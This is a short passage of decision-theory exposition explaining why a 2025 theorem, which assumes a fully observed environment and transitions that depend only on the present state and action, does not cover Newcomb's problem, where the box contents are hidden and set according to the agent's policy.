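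The 2025 theorem covers choices that affect later states, but it doesn't cover Newcomb's problem. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, but the contents of the opaque box are hidden. It also assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, but the chance that the box is full depends on the agent's policy, because the predictor fills the box according to how the agent is going to choose.
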